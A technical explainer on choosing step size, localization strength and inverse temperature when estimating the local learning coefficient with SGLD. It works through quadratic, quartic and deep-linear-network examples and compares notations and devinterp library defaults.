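# Choosing step size, localization strength and inverse temperature when estimating the local learning coefficient

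## What is estimated and which settings must be chosen

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a neural network's loss is around a particular set of weights, or how much room there is to change those weights without making the loss much worse. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights give the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's global quantity to single trained networks and proposed estimating the LLC with a noisy form of gradient descent. Researchers use the estimates to compare trained models and to follow a model through training.

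The estimate depends on settings that the user chooses beforehand, including the sampler's step size, how strongly a restoring force pulls the sampler back toward the trained weights (localization strength), and how much the loss counts relative to the noise (inverse temperature). Different settings can give quite different estimates for the same network. The true value is unknown for most networks, so users usually can't check an estimate against it.

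### Volume scaling

Call the trained weights w*, the reference point, and suppose that they sit at a local minimum of the loss L. Now take all the nearby weights whose loss is below L(w*) + δ, for some small tolerance δ, and let V(δ) be the volume they fill. As δ shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

$$V(\delta) \approx c\,\delta^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance δ decreases, so many nearby weights remain almost as good as w*. Halving an already small tolerance increases the number of bits needed to specify the weights by about λ. The full definition in Lau and colleagues has an extra factor, a power of −log δ, which drops out in the simplest case.

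Three losses in a single weight w show how the exponent behaves.

- If L = w², the loss stays below δ for |w| < δ^(1/2). The interval has length 2δ^(1/2), so the direction contributes 1/2.
- If L does not depend on w at all, the interval never shrinks, and the direction contributes 0.
- If L = w⁴, the interval has length 2δ^(1/4), and the direction contributes 1/4.

When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate directions, their contributions add. A network with d weights in an ordinary quadratic bowl therefore has an LLC of d/2, however steep the bowl is. When the terms are multiplied instead, only the flattest factor determines the exponent. Lau and colleagues give the example L = w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC is 1/4. Layers of a network multiply each other's weights, so in practice nobody can find the LLC by counting weights.

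### The estimator

Measuring a volume in millions of dimensions directly is hopeless. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights from a distribution concentrated around w*, the localized posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

L_n is the average loss on the n training examples. The first term makes low-loss weights more likely, and the inverse temperature β says how strongly. The second term makes weights far from w* less likely, with a localization strength γ. The LLC estimate is then

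$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

In words: average the loss over the sampled weights, subtract the baseline loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

If the power law holds exactly and we ignore the γ term, we can show why the rise in loss gives the volume exponent. The density of volume at loss δ above the baseline is the derivative of V, which is proportional to δ^(λ−1). The posterior weights this density by exp(−nβδ), which gives a gamma distribution over δ with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ for any value of nβ.

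In a real network, the power law holds only close to the minimum, the γ term cuts off part of the volume, and the training loss is used in place of the population loss that the theory describes. The estimate therefore depends on nβ and γ even with perfect sampling. By the same calculation, nβ sets how far above the baseline one examines the loss. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 60 means that the sampled loss averages 2 above the baseline.

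Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following a result of Watanabe's. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses the same formula with a general β, and many experiments use a much smaller nβ than n/log n, partly to keep the sampler stable.

### The sampler and its settings

To draw the weights, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which looks like ordinary minibatch training with noise added at every step:

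$$\Delta w = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\right] + \mathcal{N}(0,\varepsilon)$$

L_m is the average loss on a minibatch of m examples. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the Gaussian noise, with variance ε in every coordinate, moves them randomly. The balance between the three determines how high the loss settles. One run of this process is called a chain, and each recorded sample a draw.

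The original SGLD algorithm used a schedule for the step size ε, but the version for LLC estimation keeps ε constant. The chain therefore samples the localized posterior only approximately, and the error grows with ε. No theorem gives a safe value for ε. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the existing guarantees of global convergence for SGLD rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks.

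A user has the following things to decide.

1. The step size ε. A larger one covers more ground per step and makes a larger numerical error.
2. The localization strength γ. In a direction that the loss ignores, a chain run for long enough spreads to a standard deviation of 1/√γ around w*.
3. The product nβ. The factors β and n never act separately, so nβ is the number to report.
4. The number of chains. All of them start at w* and differ in their random noise. The spread between chains shows how noisy the estimate is, but it cannot reveal an error that they all share.
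5. The number of steps per chain, and how many steps pass between draws.
6. The burn-in, meaning the early steps that the user discards before averaging. A chain starts at the baseline loss and has to climb, so leaving the climb in lowers the estimate.
7. The minibatch size m. Minibatch gradients bring in noise of their own, on top of the noise that SGLD adds on purpose. If a coordinate of the gradient has variance s² across single examples, the ratio of the unwanted variance to the intended one is about ε(nβ)²s²/(4m). Doubling the batch halves it; doubling nβ quadruples it.
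8. Which loss to record. SGLD computes the minibatch loss anyway in order to get the gradient, and Lau and colleagues reuse that value as an unbiased stand-in for the loss on the whole dataset. The alternative is to evaluate each draw on other or larger batches, which costs extra forward passes and gives less noisy values.

The baseline loss involves a similar choice, and here the noise matters more. Lau and colleagues' pseudocode computes the baseline on the full dataset. Computing it on a few batches saves time but introduces a fixed error that further sampling doesn't average out, and the formula multiplies that error by nβ. At nβ = 30, a baseline error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 0.03, which hardly matters. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, and the same error shifts the estimate by 72.

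### Converting between notations

Published settings for ε, γ and nβ use several notations, so copying a value from one notation to another without converting it can give a setting that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) expands the bracket in the SGLD update and sweeps over the resulting coefficients, β̃ = εβn/2 for the gradient and γ̃ = εγ/2 for the pull back toward w*. The gradient has a plus sign there, so it must be the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. The symbol β̃ is ambiguous across papers, since it stands for nβ in *From Global to Local*. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) expresses localization as a variance, σ² = 1/γ. It also uses a preconditioned sampler that adapts the step size to each weight, so its step sizes have no fixed equivalent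 in plain SGLD. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses a localization radius h and a rate η, with a pull-back coefficient of η/h², which matches εγ/2 if γ = 1/h² and ε = 2η. The meaning of γ changes even within Lau and colleagues' paper, from the radius of a ball around w* to the strength of the pull a few paragraphs later, so a larger γ first means more freedom and then less.

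*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input, uses ε = 0.00005, γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, with batches of 1,024. Each of its 8 chains runs for 4,000 steps, of which the first 2,500 are burn-in and the remaining 1,500 are kept as draws.

| Notation | Step size | Localization | Weight on the loss | The same setting |
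|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SGLD | ε | γ | nβ | ε = 0.00005, γ = 0.01, nβ = 30 |
| devinterp library | `lr` = ε | `localization` = γ | `nbeta` (version 1) or `n_beta` (version 2) = nβ | `lr` = 0.00005, `localization` = 0.01, `n_beta` = 30 |
| Rescaled pair | ε | γ̃ = εγ/2 | β̃ = εβn/2 | ε = 0.00005, γ̃ = 0.00000025, β̃ = 0.00075 |
| Prior variance | ε (plain SGLD only) | σ² = 1/γ | nβ | ε = 0.00005, σ² = 100, nβ = 30 |
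| Radius and rate | η = ε/2 | h = 1/√γ | nβ | η = 0.000025, h = 10, nβ = 30 |

The spring is much weaker than γ = 0.01 suggests. With γ̃ = 0.00000025, it undoes 0.000025% of the chain's displacement from w* at each step, or about 0.1% over all 4,000 steps. In a direction that doesn't affect the loss, the added noise carries the chain to a typical distance of √(4,000 × 0.00005) ≈ 0.45 from w*, while the localized posterior has a standard deviation of 10. So the spring has almost no effect in such directions, and the chain stays near w* because it stops after 4,000 steps.

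Notation also affects what a sweep over settings varies. Halving ε while holding β̃ at 0.00075 doubles nβ = 2β̃/ε from 30 to 60, so the chain samples a different distribution and the factor in front of the estimator has to change with nβ. Halving ε at a fixed nβ changes only how accurately and how fast the chain samples the same distribution. The radius form has a similar problem. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* includes a sweep over h at a fixed step and warns that the coefficient η/h² also changes, so the sweep does not separate the effect of the radius from numerical error.

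### What the devinterp library supplies

The research organisation Timaeus created devinterp, a Python library that runs the chains and computes the estimate. Timaeus' *devinterp.optim package* documents the sampler, which in version 1 defaults to a step size of 0.01, a localization strength of 0 and an nβ of 1. The function that runs the chains, documented in Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, replaces that nβ with the batch size divided by the logarithm of the batch size. Its other defaults are 10 chains, 100 draws per chain, one step between draws and no burn-in. Unless the user supplies a baseline loss, the function computes one by averaging the loss at w* over as many batches as there are chains.

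Taking these values as recommendations would be a mistake. The default step size is 200 times the one in the table, and the default localization strength of 0 leaves the posterior unlocalized. The default burn-in is shorter than the default number of draws, which triggers the function's own warning. The rule for nβ uses the batch size where Lau and colleagues use the dataset size, so batches of 1,024 give an nβ of about 148, while a dataset of a million would give about 72,000. The older argument for nβ is named `temperature` but holds an inverse temperature, so raising it lowers the sampling temperature.

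Version 1 of Timaeus' *devinterp package* also has a tool for sweeps. Its default grid has eight step sizes between 0.000001 and 0.01 and eight values of β, or 64 runs for one set of weights. The grid does not vary γ, which the user must fix beforehand. The sampler's documentation calls choosing the settings "more of an art than a science", and the list of known issues in *DevInterp* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses the same words about LLC estimation as a whole.

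The project page for version 2.0, Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026), *DevInterp*, no longer uses that phrase. It warns more plainly that all sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters and links to a guide for choosing them. The new interface assumes a language model that predicts the next token, though users can pass in a different loss. The function `llc()` takes the model, the data to sample with, and the datasets on which to record the loss. It returns the mean estimate, the estimate for each chain, and the loss trace, which is the sampled loss at every step of every chain, including burn-in. The lower-level sampling function also accepts a number of batches per draw for each dataset on which the loss is recorded.

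The example on the page uses a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, 4 chains and 200 draws, but the page does not present these values as suitable for other models. None of its examples sets a localization strength, burn-in or batch size, and the page gives no defaults for them, so anyone reporting a reproducible estimate has to set all three explicitly or look up the defaults in the code.

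## A quadratic loss worked by hand

Most of the errors that bad settings cause already occur on a quadratic loss, where one can calculate them exactly. Take

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i w_i^2$$

and put the reference point at the minimum, w* = 0, so that the baseline loss is zero. (A checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at a minimum, which causes trouble of its own.) The number hᵢ is the curvature in direction i. A direction with a large curvature is stiff, because a small move along it raises the loss a lot, and a direction with a small curvature is soft. As long as every hᵢ is positive, the LLC is half the number of directions, however soft some of them are.

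For this loss the localized posterior is a separate Gaussian in each direction:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i w_i^2\right\}, \qquad a_i = n\beta h_i + \gamma$$

The number aᵢ is the total strength of the pull back to w*. The loss supplies nβhᵢ of it and the spring supplies γ.

The running example has two directions, a stiff one with h = 1 and a soft one with h = 0.001. We set nβ = 100, so the loss pulls with strength nβh, which is 100 in the stiff direction and 0.1 in the soft one. The LLC is 1, and each direction should contribute ½.

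### Localization removes soft directions

Under the exact posterior, wᵢ has variance 1/aᵢ, so the average loss in direction i is ½hᵢ/aᵢ. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives the LLC estimate for a perfect sampler:

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_i \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}$$

Each direction contributes ½ times the fraction of the restoring force that comes from the loss rather than the localization term. This contribution is close to ½ if the direction's curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and close to 0 if it is well below.

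At γ = 1 the stiff direction contributes 0.495 and the soft one 0.045, for a total of 0.54. At γ = 0.01 they contribute 0.500 and 0.455, for a total of 0.95. A longer or more accurate chain at γ = 1 would still give 0.54, because that is the correct answer for that posterior. Only the ratio γ/nβ matters here, so raising nβ to 10,000 at γ = 1 also gives 0.95. (On a real network a change of nβ can do more than this, since the loss may look different at a different height above the minimum.)

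When the spring is much stronger than the loss in every direction, the formula reduces to (nβ/2γ)·Σhᵢ. The estimate is then smaller and proportional to the total curvature, whereas the LLC of a quadratic bowl depends only on the number of directions. In the example, doubling both curvatures raises the estimate from 0.045 to 0.083 at γ = 1,000, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 at γ = 0.01.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) use the same formula in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* and point out that it gives half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters in 1992. To test how far from the trained weights a quadratic approximation can fairly replace the real loss, they sampled the weights of seven components of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, with each loss. When the spring limited the weights'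 movement to about 5% of their typical size, the two estimates agreed to within 1.2%. At 15%, the real loss gave estimates 1–10% higher. At 40%, its estimates were as much as 30–60% higher for the MLP layers, although some of those chains failed the convergence checks.

### Large steps inflate stiff directions

With the full gradient, one SGLD step in a single direction is

$$w_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon a}{2}\right)w_t + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_t$$

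where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The step multiplies the old variance by (1 − εa/2)² and adds ε. The variance v stops changing when v = (1 − εa/2)²v + ε, and solving this for v gives

$$v = \frac{1}{a\,(1 - \varepsilon a/4)}$$

The exact posterior has variance 1/a, so the chain's variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4), and so is the direction's contribution to the estimate. The reason is that each step follows the gradient at its starting point for the whole length of the step. In a stiff direction the chain overshoots. At εa = 2 a step cancels the old position completely and leaves only fresh noise, whose variance ε is twice the correct value. Beyond that, each step lands on the other side of the minimum, and at εa = 4 it lands as far away as it started. From there on the variance grows without bound, which is divergence. The stiffest direction therefore sets the stability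 limit:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{4}{a_{\max}}$$

In the example with γ = 1, a is 101 in the stiff direction and the step size limit is about 0.04. A step size of 0.01, a quarter of the limit, raises the stiff contribution from 0.495 to 0.66, while a step size of 0.001 raises it to 0.508. In general, a step size at a fraction f of the limit multiplies the stiffest contribution by 1/(1 − f), so keeping this error near 5% requires a step size of about a twentieth of the limit.

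The chain at ε = 0.01 looks normal because its loss trace rises within a few steps and then stays level, but it levels off at the wrong value. Checking for divergence rules out only the largest step sizes, where the error is already huge.

The limit depends on nβ, so researchers often shrink the step as they raise nβ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* does this in a test on L = u², with nβ = 10,000 and a step size that converts to ε = 0.00001. The curvature of L is 2, so εa is 0.2 and the formula predicts an estimate of 0.526 instead of 0.5. The same rule would give nearly the same 5% error at any other nβ.

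### Short chains read low

A chain starts at w*, where the variance is zero. Applying the update t times gives

$$v_t = \frac{1}{a(1-\varepsilon a/4)}\left[1 - \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon a}{2}\right)^{2t}\right]$$

For small steps, the bracket is close to 1 − exp(−εat). The direction reaches 63% of its final contribution after 1/(εa) steps (its relaxation time) and 95% after 3/(εa) steps.

At γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the stiff direction relaxes in 10 steps, while the soft direction takes about 9,000 steps to reach 63% of its final value and 27,000 to reach 95%. If we run the chain for 4,000 steps and discard the first 2,500 as burn-in, the soft direction averages 30% of its final value over the remaining steps. The estimate is then 0.65, well below the exact posterior's 0.95. Without burn-in it would be 0.60. The improvement is small because burn-in fully removes the error only in directions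 that have relaxed by the time it ends.

Here too, the problem is hard to see in the loss trace. Over the 1,500 steps we keep, the soft direction's contribution to nβL rises slowly from 0.11 to 0.16. The stiff direction makes nβL fluctuate from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which hides the rise in a single chain. A slow rise can be easier to see in a large network, because the fluctuations of its many directions partly average out.

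Ji and colleagues did see one in a sweep over the attention heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B at many training checkpoints. They ran chains of 160 steps and kept the last 60 as draws. In 90.5% of 20,654 cases, the mean loss was higher in the second half of those draws than in the first. Averaging only the 60 draws instead of all 160 steps typically raised the estimate by a factor of 1.89, though the ranking of the components barely changed, with a median correlation of 0.994. Ji and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as finite-time responses, not equilibrium values. The stable ranking is somewhat reassuring, but both averages come from the same short chains, so it doesn't show whether much longer chains would rank the components in the same way.

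When t is far below 1/(εa), the variance is simply εt and the contribution is ½nβhεt, which is proportional to the curvature. A chain that stops early therefore measures curvature, as does a chain with a very strong spring. Stopping after t steps limits the soft directions about as much as a spring of strength 1/(εt). For the regression transformers in the notation table, that strength is about 5 by the end of the run, while the nominal γ is 0.01.

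A smaller step size makes this worse unless the chain is proportionally longer. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that a small step is stable but "may freeze", giving an LLC estimate near zero. In the example, ε = 0.000001 with the same 4,000 steps and 2,500 of burn-in gives an estimate of 0.14.

Even after burn-in, successive draws are strongly correlated. The loss depends on w², whose correlation decays like exp(−εak) over k steps, so the soft direction gives roughly one independent draw every 2/(εa), or 18,000, steps. Reducing the random error from this one direction to 0.05 would take about 165 independent draws, or 3 million steps in total. Running several chains in parallel divides those steps among them, but every chain starts at w* and needs its own full burn-in.

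### Minibatches add noise of their own

The earlier formula for minibatch noise follows from the SGLD update. Averaging over m independently chosen examples divides the per-example gradient variance s² by m, and SGLD multiplies the gradient by εnβ/2. Dividing the resulting variance by the intended ε gives the ratio

$$r = \frac{\varepsilon\,(n\beta)^2 s^2}{4m}$$

and the chain's variance in that direction grows by a factor of 1 + r. Putting all four effects together, direction i contributes the following after t steps:

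$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h_i}{a_i}\cdot\frac{1+r_i}{1-\varepsilon a_i/4}\cdot\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon a_i}{2}\right)^{2t}\right]$$

With ε = 0.001, nβ = 100 and s² = 1, the ratio r is 2.5/m. Batches of one example would multiply the contribution by 3.5, batches of 32 would increase it by 8%, and batches of 1,024 would increase it by 0.2%.

If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model describes the data correctly, s² equals the curvature h, by a standard result in statistics. When γ is also small, the minibatch error r is nβ/m times the step-size error εa/4. Minibatch noise therefore contributes more error than the step size only when nβ exceeds the batch size m.

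With nβ = 30 and batches of 1,024, the minibatch error is 3% of the step-size error, small enough to ignore. At nβ = 72,000, the earlier figure for a million examples, it is 70 times the step-size error. With h = 1 and this larger nβ, the stability limit is ε = 0.000056, but keeping r below 5% requires ε below about 0.00000004. This is a good reason to use a smaller nβ. It also partly justifies devinterp's batch-size rule, which always keeps nβ below the batch size.

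The calculation assumes that each batch is drawn independently at random. Lau and colleagues instead shuffle the dataset once and go through it in order, so the minibatch errors at a fixed point cancel over a full pass. The formula therefore overstates the noise in directions that take many passes to relax. The cancellation doesn't reduce the noise in directions that relax within a few steps.

### Why no single step size suits every direction

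The stiff direction limits how large ε can be, and the soft direction determines how many steps the chain needs at that ε. If we allow a relative error of b in the stiffest direction, ε can be about 4b/a_max, and the softest direction then has a relaxation time of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon a_{\min}} = \frac{1}{4b}\cdot\frac{a_{\max}}{a_{\min}}$$

With γ = 0.01 the ratio of the two strengths is 909, so one relaxation time takes about 4,500 steps at a 5% error. Halving ε halves the error and doubles the number of steps. If the ratio were a million, one relaxation time would take 5 million steps at the same 5% error.

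Increasing γ to 1 reduces the ratio to 92, and the chain needs a tenth as many steps. It converges sooner because the stronger localization confines it along the soft direction, which was the slow one, but this also reduces that direction's contribution from 0.455 to 0.045.

We repeat the example at γ = 0.01, using chains of 4,000 steps with a burn-in of 2,500 and no minibatch noise. The exact posterior gives 0.50 for the stiff direction and 0.45 for the soft one.

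| Step size ε | Stiff direction | Soft direction | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.05 | diverges | 0.45 | diverges |

Between ε = 0.00001 and ε = 0.0001 the estimate stays near half the LLC, changing by only 8%, because the stiff direction has finished relaxing and the soft one has hardly begun. Someone sweeping over step sizes would see a plateau there and might well choose a value from the middle, which would underestimate the LLC by about half.

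Near ε = 0.0065 the estimate equals the correct LLC of 1, but only because the errors in the two directions cancel. The stiff direction contributes 0.60 and the soft one 0.41. The errors wouldn't cancel with a different chain length or different curvatures, so matching a known value at one setting is weak evidence that the setting is good.

The same conflict appeared in Ji and colleagues' runs on Pythia-1B, even though they had removed two of the errors above. They used full-batch gradients and corrected the step-size error by accepting or rejecting each proposed step. They paired runs on the real loss with runs on its quadratic approximation, and both runs passed the convergence check in 405 of 630 pairs. Many of the failures came at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above. Ji and colleagues explain that the stiffest directions forced a small step there and the others decorrelated slowly.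 Better sampling at each step doesn't remove the problem if every direction must still use the same step size.

### Quartic and flat directions

Neural networks also have directions in which the curvature at w* is zero. If we add a third direction to the example, with loss w⁴, it should contribute ¼ and raise the LLC to 1.25.

Without a spring, the posterior in this direction is proportional to exp(−nβw⁴), and typical values of w are of order (nβ)^(−1/4). At that distance the spring term γw²/2 is of order γ/√(nβ), so the spring has little effect if γ is well below √(nβ), which is 10 in the example. Numerical integration gives a contribution of 0.250 at γ = 0.01, 0.242 at γ = 1, 0.18 at γ = 10 and 0.02 at γ = 100. The soft quadratic direction is much more sensitive, since the spring has little effect there only if γ is well below nβh = 0.1. At γ = 1 the spring reduces the contribution of the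 soft quadratic direction by nine tenths and that of the quartic direction by 3%.

Step size also works differently here. In a quadratic direction a given ε is either stable everywhere or nowhere. The gradient of w⁴ grows as w³, so for any ε there is a distance beyond which the chain overshoots to a point farther away than where it started. Ignoring the noise and the spring, a step takes w to w − 2εnβw³, and this overshoot begins at

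$$|w| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon n\beta}}$$

Once the chain passes this threshold, it moves away faster and faster. At ε = 0.001 and nβ = 100 the threshold is 3.2, while a typical |w| is 0.18. A chain of any practical length will therefore stay below the threshold, though one that ran forever would eventually cross it.

*From Global to Local* cites a 2011 result of Hutzenthaler and colleagues that Langevin sampling with a fixed step diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. The paper also proves that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the result applies to any such network with two or more layers. This rules out a general guarantee, but a few thousand steps starting from a minimum can still behave well, as they do in the quartic example.

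If we add a direction with h = 0, the loss is constant along it. This direction contributes nothing to the estimate, but the chain still spreads along it towards a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 10 at γ = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, the chain takes 100,000 steps to get most of the way, and after 4,000 steps the standard deviation is about 2.

The wandering does no harm in this example, but in a real network a direction that is flat near w* may not be flat at a distance of 2 or 10. Whether such a distance is large depends on the size of the weights. For a single attention head in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues' sweep used ε = 0.000025, and noise alone would move each weight by about 0.063 in 160 steps. Across all components and checkpoints, this predicted movement was typically 2.59 times the size of an ordinary weight. For the whole model at its final checkpoint, the loss on the test task, matching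 brackets, rose from 1.38 to 10.56 during sampling. It rose to 11.59 with the loss gradient switched off, so the chain was close to a pure random walk and had long since left the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

Stronger localization would not have fixed these estimates. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights to 5% of their typical size requires a γ of about 700,000, whereas the sweep used values from 0.012 to 0.1. At that strength the loss gradient is negligible, and the localization term almost entirely determines what the chain samples. The estimate then measures total curvature.

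### A 2026 theory of SGLD tuning

The formulas above are special cases of a more general theory in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Wang, Ding and Huggins, 2026). The theory replaces the loss on each training example by its quadratic approximation at the minimum and derives exactly how SGD or SGLD behaves on the result. The paper's step size equals εnβ/2 in the notation used here, and its inverse temperature equals nβ. After this conversion, its equation for the chain's covariance gives the same step-size and minibatch effects, and its condition on the step size becomes εa < 4. The correlation time for the slowest direction is 4/(εa) − 1 steps, or 36,000 in the example. This is twice the figure above because it is the correlation time of the weight, while the loss depends on the weight's square.

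Their theory adds an effect that the hand calculation leaves out. Training examples differ in curvature as well as in gradient, so minibatch noise increases as the chain moves away from w*. If the curvature in one direction has variance σ² across examples, combining their equations gives

$$v = \frac{1+r}{a(1-\varepsilon a/4) - \varepsilon (n\beta)^2\sigma^2/(4m)}$$

The variance now becomes infinite before εa reaches 4. With a negligible spring and σ equal to h, this happens at εa = 2 for batches of one example and at 3.9 for batches of 32. For common batch sizes, the correction to the stability limit is small.

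Wang and colleagues want the spread of the chain to match the statistical uncertainty of the fitted parameters, which is a different goal from LLC estimation. They let minibatch noise supply that spread, and their experiments use plain SGD without added noise. In a simulated linear regression with 50 parameters and 5,000 examples, they compared their tuning with older rules that treat the chain as moving continuously in time, which amounts to dropping the factor 1/(1 − εa/4). With batches of 16, the two did about equally well, with relative covariance errors of 0.66 and 0.67. With batches of 500, which call for larger steps, the error was 0.67 for their tuning and 0.98 for the older rules.

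Replacing the single step size with a matrix can resolve the conflict between stiff and soft directions. If the step in each direction is inversely proportional to a, every direction relaxes at the same rate. But the number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries. Wang and colleagues recommend the method for low to moderate dimensions. Giving each weight its own step size requires only one number per weight, but it helps less when the soft directions are combinations of many weights.

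Their proof that the quadratic approximation is accurate needs three assumptions, and degenerate losses cause trouble for all of them.

- The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is above some positive number everywhere. Quartic and flat directions have zero curvature at w*. The spring can restore strong convexity if the loss is at least convex, but only with a minimum curvature of γ/nβ, which is 0.0001 in the example, and the error bound gets worse as this number shrinks.
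- The curvature must also have an upper limit, and so must its rate of change. For w⁴ the curvature is 12w², which has no upper limit.
- The loss on every single example must be convex, and products of weights from different layers generally give losses that are not.

The quadratic approximation fails badly in the quartic direction. The curvature there is zero at w*, so the approximation is flat in that direction and predicts a variance of 1/γ = 100 at γ = 0.01. The true variance is 0.034, about 3,000 times smaller. The approximation also predicts that this direction contributes nothing to the LLC, but the correct contribution is ¼.

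The other test loss in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* is L = u²v², which involves a product of weights and has an LLC of ½. With the paper's nβ of 10,000 and localization radius of 2 (γ = 0.25), the loss and spring together stop being convex along the diagonal u = v once u exceeds 0.0035. The stiffness in u is proportional to v², so it changes as the chain moves along the valley where u is near zero. At ε = 0.00001, motion in u becomes unstable when |v| passes 4.5, and motion in v becomes unstable when |u| does. About one draw in 300 from the exact posterior lies in one of these unstable regions. A perfect sampler avoids that instability but still gives an estimate of 0.43 instead of 0.5, because the volume law for this loss includes the logarithmic factor, whose effect fades slowly as nβ grows.

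Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bounds are limited by the assumption of strong convexity. The equations for the covariance and the minibatch noise don't require this assumption, and they also predicted the covariance well for a small network with hidden layers of two and three units. That is encouraging for directions with clear curvature, but a network with five hidden units gives little evidence about the many nearly flat directions of a large network.

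## Deep linear networks: tuning against a known answer

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many sets of weights give the same product, so the loss has flat valleys like those of ordinary networks. In the smallest example, L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The LLC is ½ everywhere on that curve, whereas an isolated quadratic minimum in two weights has an LLC of 1. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the LLC of deep linear networks of any depth and width. One can therefore compare an estimate for a network with millions of weights against the exact value, which nobody can yet do for deep nonlinear networks.

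The formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all the global minima, so a particular global minimum can have a higher LLC. Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small in these networks but have no proof.

### One setting for each size group

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size groups. They drew the depth and layer widths at random and gave about half the weight matrices a randomly chosen rank. Each network's own outputs served as the training labels, so its weights were an exact global minimum and were used as the reference point w*. All groups used γ = 1, β = 1/log n, batches of 500 and a burn-in of 90% of the chain. The step size and the number of steps varied by group.

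| Number of weights | Layers | Widths | nβ | Step size ε | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 8,700 | 0.0000005 | 10,000 | 99 |
| about 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 8,700 | 0.0000005 | 10,000 | 100 |
| about 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 72,000 | 0.0000001 | 50,000 | 100 |
| about 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 72,000 | 0.00000005 | 50,000 | 99 |
| about 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 72,000 | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 93 |
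| about 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 72,000 | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 54 |

Lau and colleagues conclude that the estimates are accurate in all six groups. They repeated the test at weights that SGD had found, which is closer to normal use, and the estimates were still accurate. They plot the relative errors for each group but give no average or worst case in the text. Some chains diverged and dropped out, so the result covers only the runs that finished.

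*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) presents the same experiments and advises tuning separately for each model size, because larger models tend to need smaller steps. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The step size falls by a factor of 25 from top to bottom, but nβ rises by a factor of 8 when the dataset grows from 100,000 to a million examples. Stability depends on the product εnβ, which falls only by a factor of 3 overall and rises between the second and third groups.

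According to the quadratic formulas, with these settings a direction in the largest group reaches 95% of its contribution by the end of burn-in if its curvature is above about 0.05, and the step-size error stays below 5% if its curvature is below about 130. The localization strength γ matters only for curvatures near 0.00001, so the chain length determines which low-curvature directions are measured.

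### Why noiseless labels make the test easier

The network fits every example perfectly at the generating weights, so the baseline loss and the gradient on every minibatch are zero there. Two of the errors from the earlier sections therefore almost disappear.

They would come back with noisy labels. By the earlier rule, the minibatch error would be about 145 times the step-size error at nβ = 72,000 and batches of 500. The linear-network results are good evidence that SGLD can handle flat valleys in very high dimensions, but they provide little evidence about whether n/log n is a workable nβ for a network trained on real data.

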